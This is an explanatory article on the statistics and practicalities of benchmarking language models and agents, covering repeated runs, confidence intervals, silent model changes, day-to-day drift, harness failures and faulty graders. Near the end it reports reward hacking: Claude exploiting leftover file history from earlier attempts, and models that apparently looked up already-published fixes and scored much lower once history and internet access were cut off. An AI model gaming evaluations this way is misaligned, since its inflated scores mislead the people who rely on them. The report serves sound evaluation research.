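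Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeated runs. Miller describes a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. The average variance within questions, μ_w, drops to zero, but the variance between questions, σ_b², triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error of one run stays the same, and repeating the run can no longer reduce it.

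### When new tasks cost money

If the results are meant to represent a wider population of tasks, and new tasks already exist, it is better to use attempts on new tasks than on repeats. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) derives the same rule for altered versions of a programming task, where one attempt at each new version gives the most precise average. But someone may have to write and check each new task, which can cost much more than an attempt.

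Let *c*_p be the cost of a new task and *c*_g the cost of one attempt. A budget *B* then pays for *B* / (*c*_p + *R c*_g) tasks, and the variance of the score becomes

(σ_b² + μ_w / *R*) × (*c*_p + *R c*_g) / *B*

When multiplied out, this has one term that grows with *R*, σ_b² *c*_g *R*, and one that shrinks, μ_w *c*_p / *R*. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best number of runs:

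*R*\* = √(μ_w *c*_p / (σ_b² *c*_g))

For model A, μ_w / σ_b² is 1/3. If a new task costs $54 and each run costs $2, the cost ratio is 27 and the best number of runs per task is √(27 × 1/3) = 3. If new tasks are free, the formula gives zero, which in practice means one run per task.

With a budget of $6,000, the number of runs per task has little effect on the standard error. It is 4.3 points for one run of 107 tasks, 4.1 for either three runs of 100 tasks or five runs of 93, and 4.4 for ten runs of 81. Zhou and colleagues found a similarly small effect on their benchmark. They conclude that, because repeated runs add little precision, the main reason to do them is to estimate μ_w and σ_b².

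If a score is meant to cover only a fixed set of tasks, the evaluator can't add new ones but can still choose which to repeat. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by GPT-6, used 42 tasks. It repeated the 23 with the most variable results and ran the other 19 once, for a total of 111 attempts. The overall score varied less than it did with three attempts at every task, which took 126 attempts. Every task counted equally in the average, however many times it was run. An evaluator who copies this method should use earlier results to choose which tasks to repeat, because repeating only the tasks a model has just failed would bias its score upwards.

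### Related tasks and small tests

The variance formula assumes independent tasks, but many benchmarks contain groups of similar ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics questions into templates and makes many versions of each by changing details such as the numbers. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten versions of each of ten templates.

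Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike. Forty SWE-bench Verified tasks from two projects were about as informative as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark. An evaluator can often estimate this loss of information without a pilot. In Qiu's test, published results from ten earlier agents predicted the increase in standard deviation to within 3% for a typical new agent when the tasks came from at least two projects.

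The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured rate, is also less reliable for small tests because it relies on a normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulated tests of models with true success rates from 0% to 100%. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The approximation is worst for rates near 0% or 100%. For example, a model that passes 20 out of 20 tasks has an estimated standard error of zero, so the interval contains only 100%, which would imply that the model never fails.

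The team recommends a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which common statistical software can calculate. For *n* passes in *n* tasks, the 95% Wilson interval is *n* / (*n* + 3.84) to 100%, so 20 out of 20 gives 84% to 100%. For 72 passes in 100 tasks, it is 63% to 80%, almost the same as the usual interval. The choice of interval therefore matters most for very small tests and extreme scores. The Wilson interval applies to one run of independent tasks, so evaluators shouldn't use it on pooled attempts.

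### When results vary more than the formula predicts

The fixed-task formula assumes that, for a given set of tasks, attempts succeed or fail independently. If a search tool is down for an hour during a run, many tasks may fail together, and scores will vary more from run to run than the formula predicts.

Some evidence suggests that agents' results vary more than simple statistical models allow. Buran and Čadek's *Benchmarks as Random Variables* analysed results from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of tool use. A statistical model that allowed extra variation fitted much better than the standard one, which predicts each result from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. The rankings barely changed, but the standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known security flaws,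 also found that a statistical model with extra variation fitted repeated attempts much better.

A better fit doesn't show where the extra variation comes from. An agent may be unusually good at certain tasks for its overall ability. The variance formula already accounts for that, because it uses a separate success probability for each task, but it doesn't account for faults that affect a whole run. In the test of the small coding agent, two sessions of 512 attempts produced 103 and 97 passes, a difference well within what the formula predicts.

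An evaluator can check for faults shared across tasks by comparing the standard deviation of the run scores with √(μ_w / *N*), which is 2.2 points for model A. If ten runs had a standard deviation of 4 points, something would probably be affecting many tasks at once. The check is weak with only a few runs. In a simulation of 100 tasks and five runs, Wang found that an estimate of the variance from the run scores was about 500 times as variable as one from the task results. The task results are therefore the better basis for planning, and the run scores are mainly useful for detecting faults.

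The formula also leaves out variation from prompt wording and the choice of grader model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot that varies these as well, to find which source adds the most variation.

### Choosing the numbers for a given budget

Before choosing any numbers, the evaluator should decide which tasks the conclusion is about and what size of difference would change a decision.

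With a small budget, such as 100 attempts per model, the evaluator should run 100 different tasks from as many sources as possible, once each. For two models like A, this gives an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point difference on the wider-population reading, or a 9-point difference on the fixed-task reading. A paired comparison can lower the 18-point figure. If the measured difference is much smaller, the test is usually inconclusive.

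Running only part of a benchmark can save money, but no single percentage of tasks works for every benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, used past results to find how many tasks were needed to match the full benchmark's verdict on which of two agents was better. This took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, 25% on tau-bench and 90% on SWE-bench Verified, with wrong verdicts limited to 5% and up to a quarter of comparisons left undecided.

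With a medium budget of 300 to 500 attempts per model, the choice between more tasks and more runs depends on whether more tasks are available. For a claim about the wider population of tasks, model A's standard error is 2.6 points with one run of 300 different tasks and 4.1 points with three runs of 100 tasks. If only 100 tasks exist, or the claim is only about those tasks, three to five runs are reasonable and also let you estimate μ_w and the ICC.

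An evaluator with a budget of thousands of attempts should start with a pilot of two or three runs. On the fixed-task reading, the evaluator can put the pilot's *s* into Bjarnason's formula, which gives about 20 runs of each model to detect a 2-point difference on model A's tasks. On the wider-population reading, the evaluator should use the cost rule to choose the number of runs and spend the rest of the budget on new tasks. At three runs each, model A would need about 420 tasks for a standard error of 2 points. If no more tasks are available, there is little reason to go beyond five runs on this reading, because even unlimited further runs would lower model A's standard error by only about 0.1 points.

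## Testing on more than one day

The formulas for choosing tasks and runs assume that a model's chance of passing each task stays the same throughout the test. A temporary change in that chance shifts all the runs made while it lasts. Suppose an evaluator runs the invented model A ten times in one hour, while a fault on the provider's servers lowers its success rate from 72% to 68%. The ten scores will differ by the usual few points, and their average will have a fixed-task standard error of 0.7 points. The resulting 95% interval, about 66.6% to 69.4%, excludes the model's normal rate. More runs in the same hour would narrow the interval around the lowered rate.

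Day-to-day variation means differences in score that depend on when the evaluator ran the test, beyond ordinary run-to-run variation. It has three main causes: a new version of the model under the same name, a change in the product around an unchanged model, and faults or changes in the computers and software the provider uses to run the model.

### A new version behind the same name

In their Princeton audit of delusional conversations, Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with results from SpiralBench, the benchmark on which they had based the audit. The SpiralBench results dated from mid-August, shortly after the launch of GPT-5. Both sets used the same 14 opening messages, and GPT-5 graded both. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In October, positive behaviour outweighed negative by a similar factor,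 although the human graders, who marked only the October conversations, found a smaller gap of about 2.6 to 1. ChatGPT-4o behaved about the same on both dates.

The requests for ChatGPT-5 went to the undated name "gpt-5-chat-latest", so the most likely explanation is a new version of the model. The setup may also have differed slightly between the two projects, but that would probably have changed the results for ChatGPT-4o as well. Kirgis and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that such changes make safety benchmarking "practically for naught". Evaluators can often request a dated snapshot instead, and ChatGPT-4o gave stable results even under a similar undated name.

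Providers sometimes announce that they have changed a model after its release, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol on 29 July 2026. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial, under way at the time, of about 105 short everyday tasks designed to run daily. The model's score fell slightly between 26 and 27 July, and the paper suggests that OpenAI's change may have caused the fall. However, the score on 26 July was the model's highest so far, and chance alone would usually produce a fall after a record high.

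They also cite an older study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. That study openly compared two versions of the model, so it shows how much an update can change a result but isn't evidence of a silent change.

### How often served models change

Someone who uses a model through an API can't inspect the model itself. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers ways in which a provider could hide a substitution, such as sending only a random share of requests to the other model. With open models, whose weights anyone can download, an outsider can at least compare the served model with the original. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta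 had released. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.)

To find changes over time, an observer has to repeat the same query. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and asked for one token in reply. They recorded the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens, which shift slightly when almost anything about the model changes. By comparing each 24-hour period with the next, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Lambda and Nebius AI, two of the companies they asked about earlier suspected changes, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

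That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about a 3% chance of a change during a two-week test. Running the method hourly costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach on OpenRouter return these probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a way to detect model changes using only the model's replies. It uses short prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that repeated queries at temperature zero return both. After even a tiny change to the model, these queries usually return only one of the two. The researchers monitored 53 of the cheaper endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3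 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a larger model. A request that names an exact model version can therefore be answered by a different model.

Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, perhaps because the endpoints were cheaper or the method caught different changes. Neither method shows whether the model got better or worse, and both could detect a hardware change that has no effect on benchmark scores. A detected change is therefore a reason to rerun a test, but the old score may still hold.

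### A changed product around the same model

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product, none of which affected the API.

| Change in Claude Code | Began | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
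| Fault that deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to keep text short | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort did slightly worse on most tasks but was much faster. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the old default after users complained.

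The lost reasoning came from an attempt to save money and time. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made Claude Code keep clearing it at every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repeated itself.

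The instruction to keep text short set limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no decline. It later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran. If it ran many, the worst result would exaggerate the effect, but a similar drop in two models is less likely to be luck.

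A test of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on 2 April would have run at the lower default effort. On 13 April none of the three problems was present, and on 18 April the model had the length instruction. Setting the effort explicitly would have avoided the change of default. Starting a fresh session for each task would have avoided the lost reasoning, since an automated test rarely leaves a session idle for an hour, but the test would then have missed a fault that affected real users.

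Anthropic's own tests had similar gaps. Many of its staff used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. An internal experiment with message queues made the reasoning fault harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displays reasoning hid the fault in most command-line sessions, even in the public build. The three changes also affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

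### Faults in the serving system

A provider's servers can introduce errors even when the model and the product stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. According to InfoQ (2025), a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. If the affected requests succeeded half as often as usual, a model that normally scores 72% would have scored about 66% in that hour. A wrong server setting corrupted some output from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and from Sonnet 4 for nine days. A compiler fault affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

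Some users suspect that providers deliberately serve worse answers when their servers are busy. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. This statement covers only one company and doesn't rule out faults that are more common at busy times.

### Does performance follow a daily or weekly rhythm?

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such a pattern in one dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. They tested it on one multiple-choice question from the German Physics Olympiad, about how long two batteries can power two light bulbs in different circuits. From 5 August to 31 October 2025, they asked the question ten times every three hours, with the same prompt and settings, and collected 6,930 answers. An answer earned a quarter of a point for each of the four options that the model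 correctly chose or left out. The average score was 0.632, with no clear trend over the three months.

Tschisgale and Wulff then averaged the ten answers from each time point and applied Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular waves of different lengths and measures the strength of each. Six waves passed their significance test, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. They report that these waves account for about 20% of the variance and together produce a swing of 0.139 on the scale from 0 to 1. They interpret the pattern as a daily rhythm that changes over the week, and suggest that server load may cause it.

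However, a rhythm of that size is hard to reconcile with the paper's own figures. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so even if the model never changed, the average of ten answers would have a standard error of 0.26 / √10, or about 0.08, which is a variance of 0.0068. The strengths of the six waves add up to 0.00139, which is 20.3% of the variance of the whole series, so the total variance is about 0.0069. Chance differences between answers would produce almost exactly that much. If the waves really made up 20% of the total, only 0.0055 would be left for chance, less than the 0.0068 expected. Real changes over time could still have had a standard deviation of up to about 0.03, but the data are also consistent with no change.

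The significance test was also too lenient. Tschisgale and Wulff tested about 88 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, and didn't correct for the number of tests. In a series with no rhythm, about four would pass, and there is more than a 25% chance that six or more would. Each wave that passes adds at least 3 percentage points to the share of variance "explained", so four lucky ones would account for about 12%.

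The periods also don't fit the proposed rhythm well. The study found no peak at 24 hours. A daily rhythm that changes over a week should instead produce waves of 21 and 28 hours, but the study found 21.0 and 30.9. For the 9.6-hour wave, the paper gives nearby predicted periods of 10.6 and 9.2 hours, but its formula gives 12.9 and 11.2. The swing of 0.139 is the distance between the highest and lowest points of the combined waves over a long time, so typical differences would be smaller even if the waves were real.

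The study is better evidence of stability, at least for this question. Chauvin and colleagues tracked the same snapshot hourly and also found no change between June and December 2025, but their method couldn't have detected a daily rhythm because each 24-hour window contains a full daily cycle.

GardenBench is the closest to a replication on newer models. In the second half of August 2026, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran it on 16 models, most of them once a day and the more expensive ones less often. They found that rankings changed from day to day. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%, but GPT-5.5 was ahead on 23 and 26 August. They take these changes as a sign that models may improve and degrade after release.

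One run a day isn't enough to distinguish a change in the model from ordinary variation between runs. If both models varied as much between runs as model A does, a 1-point lead would reverse on more than a third of days even if neither model changed. The benchmark always started at 2 a.m., so it couldn't show whether results varied by time of day.

A daily tracker that could separate the two would need several runs per day or many more tasks, and cost is an obstacle. An earlier project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. With 50 tasks like model A's and one run per day, the difference between two days would have to reach about 9 points to be statistically significant. Comparing whole weeks lowers this to about 3 points, but a fault that lasts one afternoon would change the weekly average too little to be noticed.

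### Why only more days reduce day-to-day variation

Let σ_d be the standard deviation of a model's true success rate from day to day, and *s* the standard deviation of a single run's score within a day. An evaluator who tests on *D* days, with *R* runs each day, gets an average with this variance:

variance = σ_d² / *D* + *s*² / (*D R*)

All runs on the same day share that day's shift, so adding runs reduces only the second term. If σ_d is 2 points, day-to-day variation contributes 2 points to the standard error after one day of testing. It contributes 2 / √4, or 1 point, after four independent days and half a point after 16.

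The following table uses 20 runs of model A, with an *s* of 2.2 points and an assumed σ_d of 2. It treats the tasks as fixed.

| Schedule | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| 20 runs on 1 day | 2.1 |
| 5 runs on each of 4 days | 1.1 |
| 2 runs on each of 10 days | 0.8 |
| 1 run on each of 20 days | 0.7 |

Every schedule uses 2,000 attempts, so spreading them over more days takes longer but requires no extra attempts. An evaluator who made all 20 runs on one day and ignored day-to-day variation would calculate a standard error of 0.5 points, about a quarter of the correct figure.

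The value of 2 points is invented, and no study covered here gives a reliable σ_d for a current leading model. An evaluator can estimate σ_d² by subtracting *s*² / *R*, the part that run-to-run variation explains, from the variance of the daily averages. But a few days give only a rough estimate. If four daily averages have a standard deviation of 2 points, the true standard deviation of such averages could be from about 1.1 to 7.5 points.

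The formula also assumes that the days are independent, and neighbouring days often aren't. Claude Code's lower default effort lasted almost five weeks, so tests run at the default on four consecutive days in March would all have used the lower setting. If the shifts on any two of those days have a correlation of 0.5, they contribute 1.6 points to the standard error instead of 1. Leaving gaps between test days can reduce the correlation, but a longer test also gives the provider more time to replace the model.

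Day-to-day variation usually matters less for a claim about a wider population of tasks. Model A's standard error for such a claim is 4.0 points with five runs. A σ_d of 2 points raises it to 4.5 if all five runs are on one day and to 4.1 if each is on a separate day.

### When alternating two models cancels a shift

If an evaluator runs model A on Monday and model B on Tuesday, any difference in test conditions between the days looks like a difference between the models. Running both models in the same period avoids this if changes in test conditions affect both equally. For example, if a slow test computer lowers both scores by 3 points, the gap between them stays the same.

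How much of the shift cancels depends on the correlation ρ between the two models' daily shifts. If both have the same σ_d, the shifts contribute this much to the variance of the lead:

2σ_d² (1 − ρ) / *D*

With a σ_d of 2 points and four days, the contribution of daily shifts to the standard error is zero if the models always shift together, 1.0 point if ρ is 0.5, and 1.4 points if their shifts are unrelated. Testing the models on separate, independent days would give 1.4 points whatever the correlation, so alternating them on the same days is no worse unless one model's score tends to rise when the other's falls.

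Alternation cancels the effect of changes in anything the models share, such as the evaluator's computers, a search tool, a website the tasks use, or a language model that grades the answers. But it may not cancel the effect completely, because a slow tool can hurt a model that uses it often more than one that rarely does.

Models from different providers run on different servers, so a fault at one provider usually won't affect the other model. Alternating runs between the two models then removes none of the fault's effect on the measured gap between them, and only testing on more days can average it out. The same can happen with two models from one provider. Anthropic's wrong server setting affected Sonnet 4 until 2 September 2025 but Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 only until 28 August, so a comparison of Sonnet 4 with Opus 4 on 30 August would have put Sonnet 4 at a disadvantage.

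Suppose A and B come from different providers, each has a σ_d of 2 points, and the evaluator runs each model five times. On the fixed-task reading, the standard error of the lead is 3.2 points if all the runs are on one day and 1.9 points if they are on five separate days. A 4-point lead would be statistically significant only with the five-day schedule.

### A schedule for the example

For two models and 100 tasks, the evaluator can divide the test into five blocks, each containing one run of both models.

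| Block | Day | Start | Model that goes first on task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday, week 1 | 09:00 | A |
| 2 | Thursday, week 1 | 21:00 | B |
| 3 | Sunday, week 1 | 15:00 | A |
| 4 | Wednesday, week 2 | 03:00 | B |
| 5 | Saturday, week 2 | 12:00 | A |

Tschisgale and Wulff recommend collecting data over one or more full weeks, at least daily and ideally every hour. Their evidence that results vary in a regular cycle is too weak to justify hourly tests, but spreading five runs across different hours, and across weekdays and weekends, requires no extra runs.

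1. Request a dated snapshot of each model if the provider offers one, and set the effort and other settings explicitly. A snapshot doesn't fix the serving system, and a chat product may offer no snapshots at all. In a product like Claude Code, record the program's version number at the start of every block.
2. Within a block, give task 1 to both models, then task 2, and so on, changing which model goes first from one task to the next. If a tool fails for ten minutes, both models then lose about the same number of tasks.
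3. Run a small fixed set of check tasks on each model before and after every block, and leave them out of the score.
4. Save the time, the returned model name and the number of reasoning tokens for every attempt.

Good check tasks are those the model passed every time in the pilot. If a model has a 99% chance of passing each of 20 such tasks, it will fail two or more in fewer than 2% of checks, so two failures are a good reason to investigate. A fault that lowered the chance to 80% would cause at least two failures in 93% of checks, but one that lowered it to 95% would do so in only about a quarter of them, so the check tasks mainly catch large faults.

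Token counts can reveal changes that leave most answers correct. In the invented test of Opus 5.5, the model used more than twice as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at medium, so a change of default like Claude Code's would show up in the token counts within the first few tasks of a block, long before it clearly affected the score.

The spread of a model's five scores is a weak check for day-to-day variation. For model A, the standard deviation of the five scores is usually 2.2 points, and it would have to exceed about 3.4 to be clear evidence of day-to-day variation. With a σ_d of 2 points, the expected standard deviation is only 3.0, so this check would usually fail to detect the variation.

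If the returned model name, the product version or the token counts change partway through, the runs before and after the change belong to different configurations. The evaluator should report the two sets of scores separately, and repeat the earlier blocks if the question is about the newer configuration. If a score is low but there is no sign that the configuration changed, the evaluator should keep it in the average, because removing bad days would make the model look better and steadier than it is.

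## Finding and handling automation failures

An automated test can record a failed call to a model as a bad decision by the model. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), language models run companies in a simulated supply chain, and the simulation recorded an order of zero and a broken rule when a call failed. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and 8 of Luna's failed.

An invalid attempt is one that did not test the model as intended, for example because of a crash, a timeout in the test system or use of the wrong model tier. Invalid attempts can lower or raise a score.

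### Failures at each stage

| Stage | Failure | Trace in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model | Wrong tier, or a fallback to another model | The returned model name differs from the requested one, or reasoning tokens drop suddenly |
| Starting the session | Session not reset | The first request has more input tokens than the task needs, or the working folder contains old files |
| Sending the task | Prompt cut off | The input token count is lower than expected, or the model asks for information that the task contained |
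| Sending the task | Rate limit | Errors with code 429, mostly when many requests run at once |
| Working on the task | Timeout | The attempt lasted exactly as long as the limit |
| Working on the task | Container killed | Exit code 137, with no final answer |
| Answering | Answer truncated | The output token count equals the limit |
| Marking | Answer not parsed | The reply contains text, but the harness extracted no answer |
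| Marking | Grader error | The verdict is missing or unreadable, or every model fails the same task |

(A container is an isolated environment, like a small separate computer, in which an agent can run commands.)

Calls can fail for different reasons. Luna's calls in *MANGO Arena* failed because the account allowed only 20 requests a minute, and the failures stopped when the harness sent requests more slowly. DeepSeek still had seven failed calls in the second round. Each used the full limit of 12,000 output tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no text. *MANGO Arena* says a higher limit is unlikely to help. But there were 22 failures in the first round, when the limit was 4,000 tokens, so raising it may already have helped.

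A session that isn't reset can make a model look better than it is. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the file history left from earlier attempts.

Long agent sessions can also run out of room for new text. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, saw this with two open models. Their harness summarised the earlier conversation when free space ran low, but sometimes it started too late to leave room for another turn. They fixed this by starting the summary when 131,000 tokens were still free, instead of 8,000.

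Refusals are easy to miss because they may not appear as errors. When a safety classifier declines a request to a recent Claude model, the API returns a normal response with "refusal" as the stop reason, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A harness that checks only for error codes will pass the empty or partial answer to the grader, which will probably mark it wrong.

### Fallback to a weaker tier

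In mid-2026, OpenAI allowed ChatGPT Plus and Go subscribers to send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours. After that, their chats switched to a mini version of the model until the limit reset. If an evaluator runs 100 tasks within three hours, with two messages per task, the allowance runs out after task 80 and the mini model answers the last 20.

If the main tier scores 72% on such tasks and the mini model 57%, the expected score is:

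0.80 × 72% + 0.20 × 57% = 57.6% + 11.4% = 69%

The loss is the share of sessions that fell back to the mini model multiplied by the score gap between the tiers, here 0.20 × 15 = 3 points. One run of 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.5 points, so a score of 69% would not look suspicious. The calculation assumes that the last 20 tasks are typical, but if the test goes from easy to hard, the mini model gets the hardest tasks.

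Usage limits differ between plans and change over time. On ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI may make a model unavailable until its allowance resets, which an evaluator would notice. By August 2026, OpenAI offered unlimited everyday text messages on the free plan, according to its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*.

Claude's apps switch models when a safeguard flags a request to a Fable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the flagged request goes to an Opus model and the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. The app displays a notice and labels the reply, but a script that copies only the reply's text would miss both. The safeguards also check files and search results, so a harmless prompt can still cause a switch. If a user turns switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

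This fallback happens through the API only if the developer sets it up. Inspect, UK AISI's test software, then records which model produced each response and the number of fallbacks in each attempt, according to *Fallbacks*.

If the question is about the main tier, all 20 sessions with the mini model are invalid, including the 11 or so that passed. An evaluator who kept those passes and reran only the failures would give the model two chances at each of these tasks. If the main tier passed 72% of the reruns, the total would come to about 75%, higher than its real score. (It would probably pass fewer, because tasks that the mini model failed tend to be harder.)

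### How memory limits change a score

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, specifies how much memory and processor power each task should have. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported that the company's scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of system errors. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container the specified resources but killed it as soon as it used more. The leaderboard's system let containers briefly exceed the specification.

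Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource levels, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. System errors fell at every step. The post gives these figures for three of the levels:

| Resource limit | System errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Starting point |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | No significant change |
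| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources, up to about three times the specification, mainly prevented crashes. System errors fell by 3.7 points, but the scores at these levels differed by less than 2 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic says that most of the attempts that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. The scores alone don't establish this, because the score would also have risen by just under 2 points if half of the attempts that no longer crashed had passed.

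Beyond that level, the extra resources helped the model solve tasks. System errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt that avoided a system error had passed, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. The tasks had also become easier because the model could now install large software packages and run tests that needed a lot of memory.

Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for other Claude models, though its size varied. It hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. It also ran a version of the experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Scores rose steadily with memory but were only 1.54 points higher with five times the usual amount. If each memory level had ten attempts per problem, the standard error of this difference from run-to-run variation could be as high as 1.5 points. It is probably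 smaller, but the SWE-bench effect is still much less certain than the one on Terminal-Bench.

Anthropic recommends giving each task's container a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. The two should be close enough that scores at each differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the resources in the task's specification meets this condition.

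It also advises readers to doubt leaderboard leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for differences in memory, but it comes mainly from one benchmark and doesn't include the additional uncertainty from tasks and runs.

### How time limits change a score

Time limits can affect scores far more than memory does. Buchanan and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark, with two harnesses. At the standard time limit, the model scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. With up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. So Codex was mostly faster and only slightly better at solving the tasks. If two setups have different time limits, even a lead of much more than 3 points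 may not show which one solves tasks better.

More than half of all failed attempts in this study ended at the time limit. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code.

Slow servers can also use up the time limit. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day and suspects that slower API responses are the cause, but it hasn't measured the effect. To check for this, the harness should record the time spent waiting for the model separately from the time spent running the agent's commands.

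### Faulty graders and tasks

Unlike a language model used as a grader, whose judgments can vary from run to run, a fixed program can make the same mistake every time. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. One problem was that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. Anthropic made both changes together, so the rise can't all be attributed to fixing the grader.

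Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Some of the 28 had more than one fault. In 16, the instructions and the checks did not match. Twelve had broken since release because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. Eight had unsuitable resources or settings. On one task, the average pass rate across models and harnesses rose from 5% to 80% after the repair. On another, it fell from 53% to 37% because the old checks had lacked the correct answer and accepted wrong ones.

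The team then compared 19 combinations of model and harness on the old and new versions. Scores changed by up to 12 points and positions by up to three places, but the overall order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Faulty tasks could still distort close comparisons, because strong models gained more from the repairs than weak ones.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports similar problems in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated review classified 200 of its 731 tasks as broken, and software engineers classified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

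The best models nevertheless pass 80.3% of the tasks, so even if they pass every sound task, they must also pass about a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have checks so weak that an incomplete repair passes. A model might also pass an unfair task by finding the official solution.

### When the answer is within reach

Many programming benchmarks use bugs that developers have already fixed, so the solution may be on the internet or in the project's saved history. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, July 2026) reports what happened when Cursor, which makes a coding product, removed access to both. Its harness deleted the history before each attempt and blocked the internet, except for downloads of software packages.

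| Model on SWE-bench Pro | Standard harness | History and internet closed off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max effort | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points in the standard harness but trailed it by 4.5 in the strict one.

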